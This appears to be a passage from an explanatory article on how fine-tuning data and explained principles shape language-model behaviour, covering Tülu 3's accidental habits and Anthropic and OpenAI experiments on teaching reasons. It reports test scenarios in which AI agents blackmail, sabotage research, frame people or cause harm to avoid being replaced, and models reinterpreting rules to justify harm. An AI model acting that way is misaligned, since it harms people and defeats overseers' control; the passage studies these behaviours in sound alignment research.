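
That experiment concerned a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct" because 93% of the training answers to such problems contain the phrase. The researchers varied the number of training answers with and without it. How often the trained models used the phrase depended on the mix, and they never used it if no training answer contained it. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model learns a probability for the phrase, much as the adults in Schuler and colleagues' study used "ka" about as often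 as they had heard it.

The invention experiment is the closest test of how a ratio works in a realistic training mix. Murray and colleagues changed a few hundred examples within a mix that had produced a working assistant, whereas most of the experiments on refusal and harmful advice used a small dataset built around the behavior being studied. Murray and colleagues also varied the rejections and acceptances separately, while many other experiments raised the share of one kind of example by removing the other.

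Even so, the result did not depend only on the ratio of rejected to accepted inventions. After the larger dataset about pushing back against users was removed, models contradicted true inventions less often. Examples about other subjects had apparently made the models more inclined to contradict people in general.

The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written replies. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning and other stages, which Murray and colleagues did not repeat for their retrained models. They did compare published versions of Tülu 3 from before and after the later stages. Some accidental habits grew stronger and others weaker, but generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

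Tülu 3 learned to use a Python algebra tool more often when a problem contains LaTeX, a notation for formulas. In one of its math datasets, 23% of the problems contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other math datasets, and 65% of the answers use the tool. Tülu 3 cannot run the tool, so it sometimes makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems raised its use of the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The effect persisted even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems.

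Ai2 trained versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same fine-tuning data. All three learned the accidental patterns that Murray and colleagues measured, though the smallest was the most consistently affected.

### Why developers want to teach reasons

Developers could add contrasting examples for every accidental cue they discover, but they cannot anticipate every situation, so some also try to teach models the reasons behind the desired behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's public description of the values it wants its models to have, argues that explained rules and good judgment tend to generalize better than unexplained rules.

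The main concern is that a narrow habit will spread. Suppose Claude learns to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this doesn't help them. It might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act on that in other situations. In Murray and colleagues' examples, a model instead links a behavior to a superficial feature. In both cases, the training examples show what to do but not why.

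The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and reports no experiments to support it. It also acknowledges that clear rules make behavior more predictable and manipulation harder, and it keeps some absolute prohibitions. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, but Anthropic now believes that models must understand the reasons for a principle in order to apply it in new situations.

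OpenAI has moved partly in the same direction. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: staying faithful to people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

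Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and still based on rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. He also criticizes the spec's examples because many have obvious answers, so they don't teach what to do in hard cases. A model trained only on plainly harmful or plainly harmless requests could likewise fail to learn how to handle hard ones.

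OpenAI has not yet published evidence that its approach improves generalization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods and will share results later. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Experiments with explanations

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent, meaning that it acted through software tools. In the fictional scenarios they used, it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Most of the model's earlier safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, so Claude 4 models had in effect learned a rule limited to some contexts.

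The first dataset used to fine-tune the model had about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declined to do something unethical. In the next version, the AI's replies also discussed the ethical reasons for declining. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

| Further training | Misaligned behavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right actions | 15% |
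| Similar scenarios, right actions with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final revision of the replies | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final revision | About 1% |

Every training scenario in both datasets ended with the right action, so the share of exceptions cannot explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Neither can the number of examples, since the researchers got similar results after cutting all the datasets to 8,000 examples.

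However, the reasons may not account for the whole improvement. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better replies by giving the model extra instructions, which also told it to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The replies may have differed in more than their explanations. The final revision of the advice dataset has the same weakness, because it involved rewriting each reply to fit the constitution as closely as possible.

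The advice dataset was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest scenario dataset, yet it worked as well in the test scenarios and better in a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the score without changing the model's behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

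Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This is partial evidence about the reinforcement learning stage that Murray and colleagues' retraining left out, but other kinds of reinforcement learning might have different effects. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

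*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) offers less direct evidence. It describes training five models to reason about whether their answers follow a set of principles. On principles absent from training, the trained models' answers won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against models that had only received the principles in a system prompt, and 66.8–86.9% against models prompted to reflect on the principles. The skill therefore carried over to new principles, but these comparisons do not test training on reasons against training on examples alone.

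A cleaner test changes only the reasons given for the examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's to a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

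The first model then preferred more affordable art, transportation and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political views. The documents had less effect when the models did not also train on the cheese examples, so both mattered. The two models trained on the same ratio of examples, so the ratio could not have determined which value each one learned.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios in which an AI agent discovers that its company may replace it and has a chance to cause harm to prevent this. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools.

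| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents that explain the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

To test whether explanations do more than add detail, researchers wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added more specific rules to match the second's length. They trained separate models on each version, using equal amounts of text. Both longer versions led to less misaligned behavior than the rules alone.

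Explaining safety rules did more than adding extra rules to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. Such reinterpretation appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning after training on the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

How much the documents help may also depend on how many examples a model sees. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With few examples, models first trained on the documents did much better. With the most examples, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misaligned behavior even without the documents, as long as the examples included written reasoning. Both versions were by then close to a perfect score, so it would take a harder test to find out whether the documents still helped.
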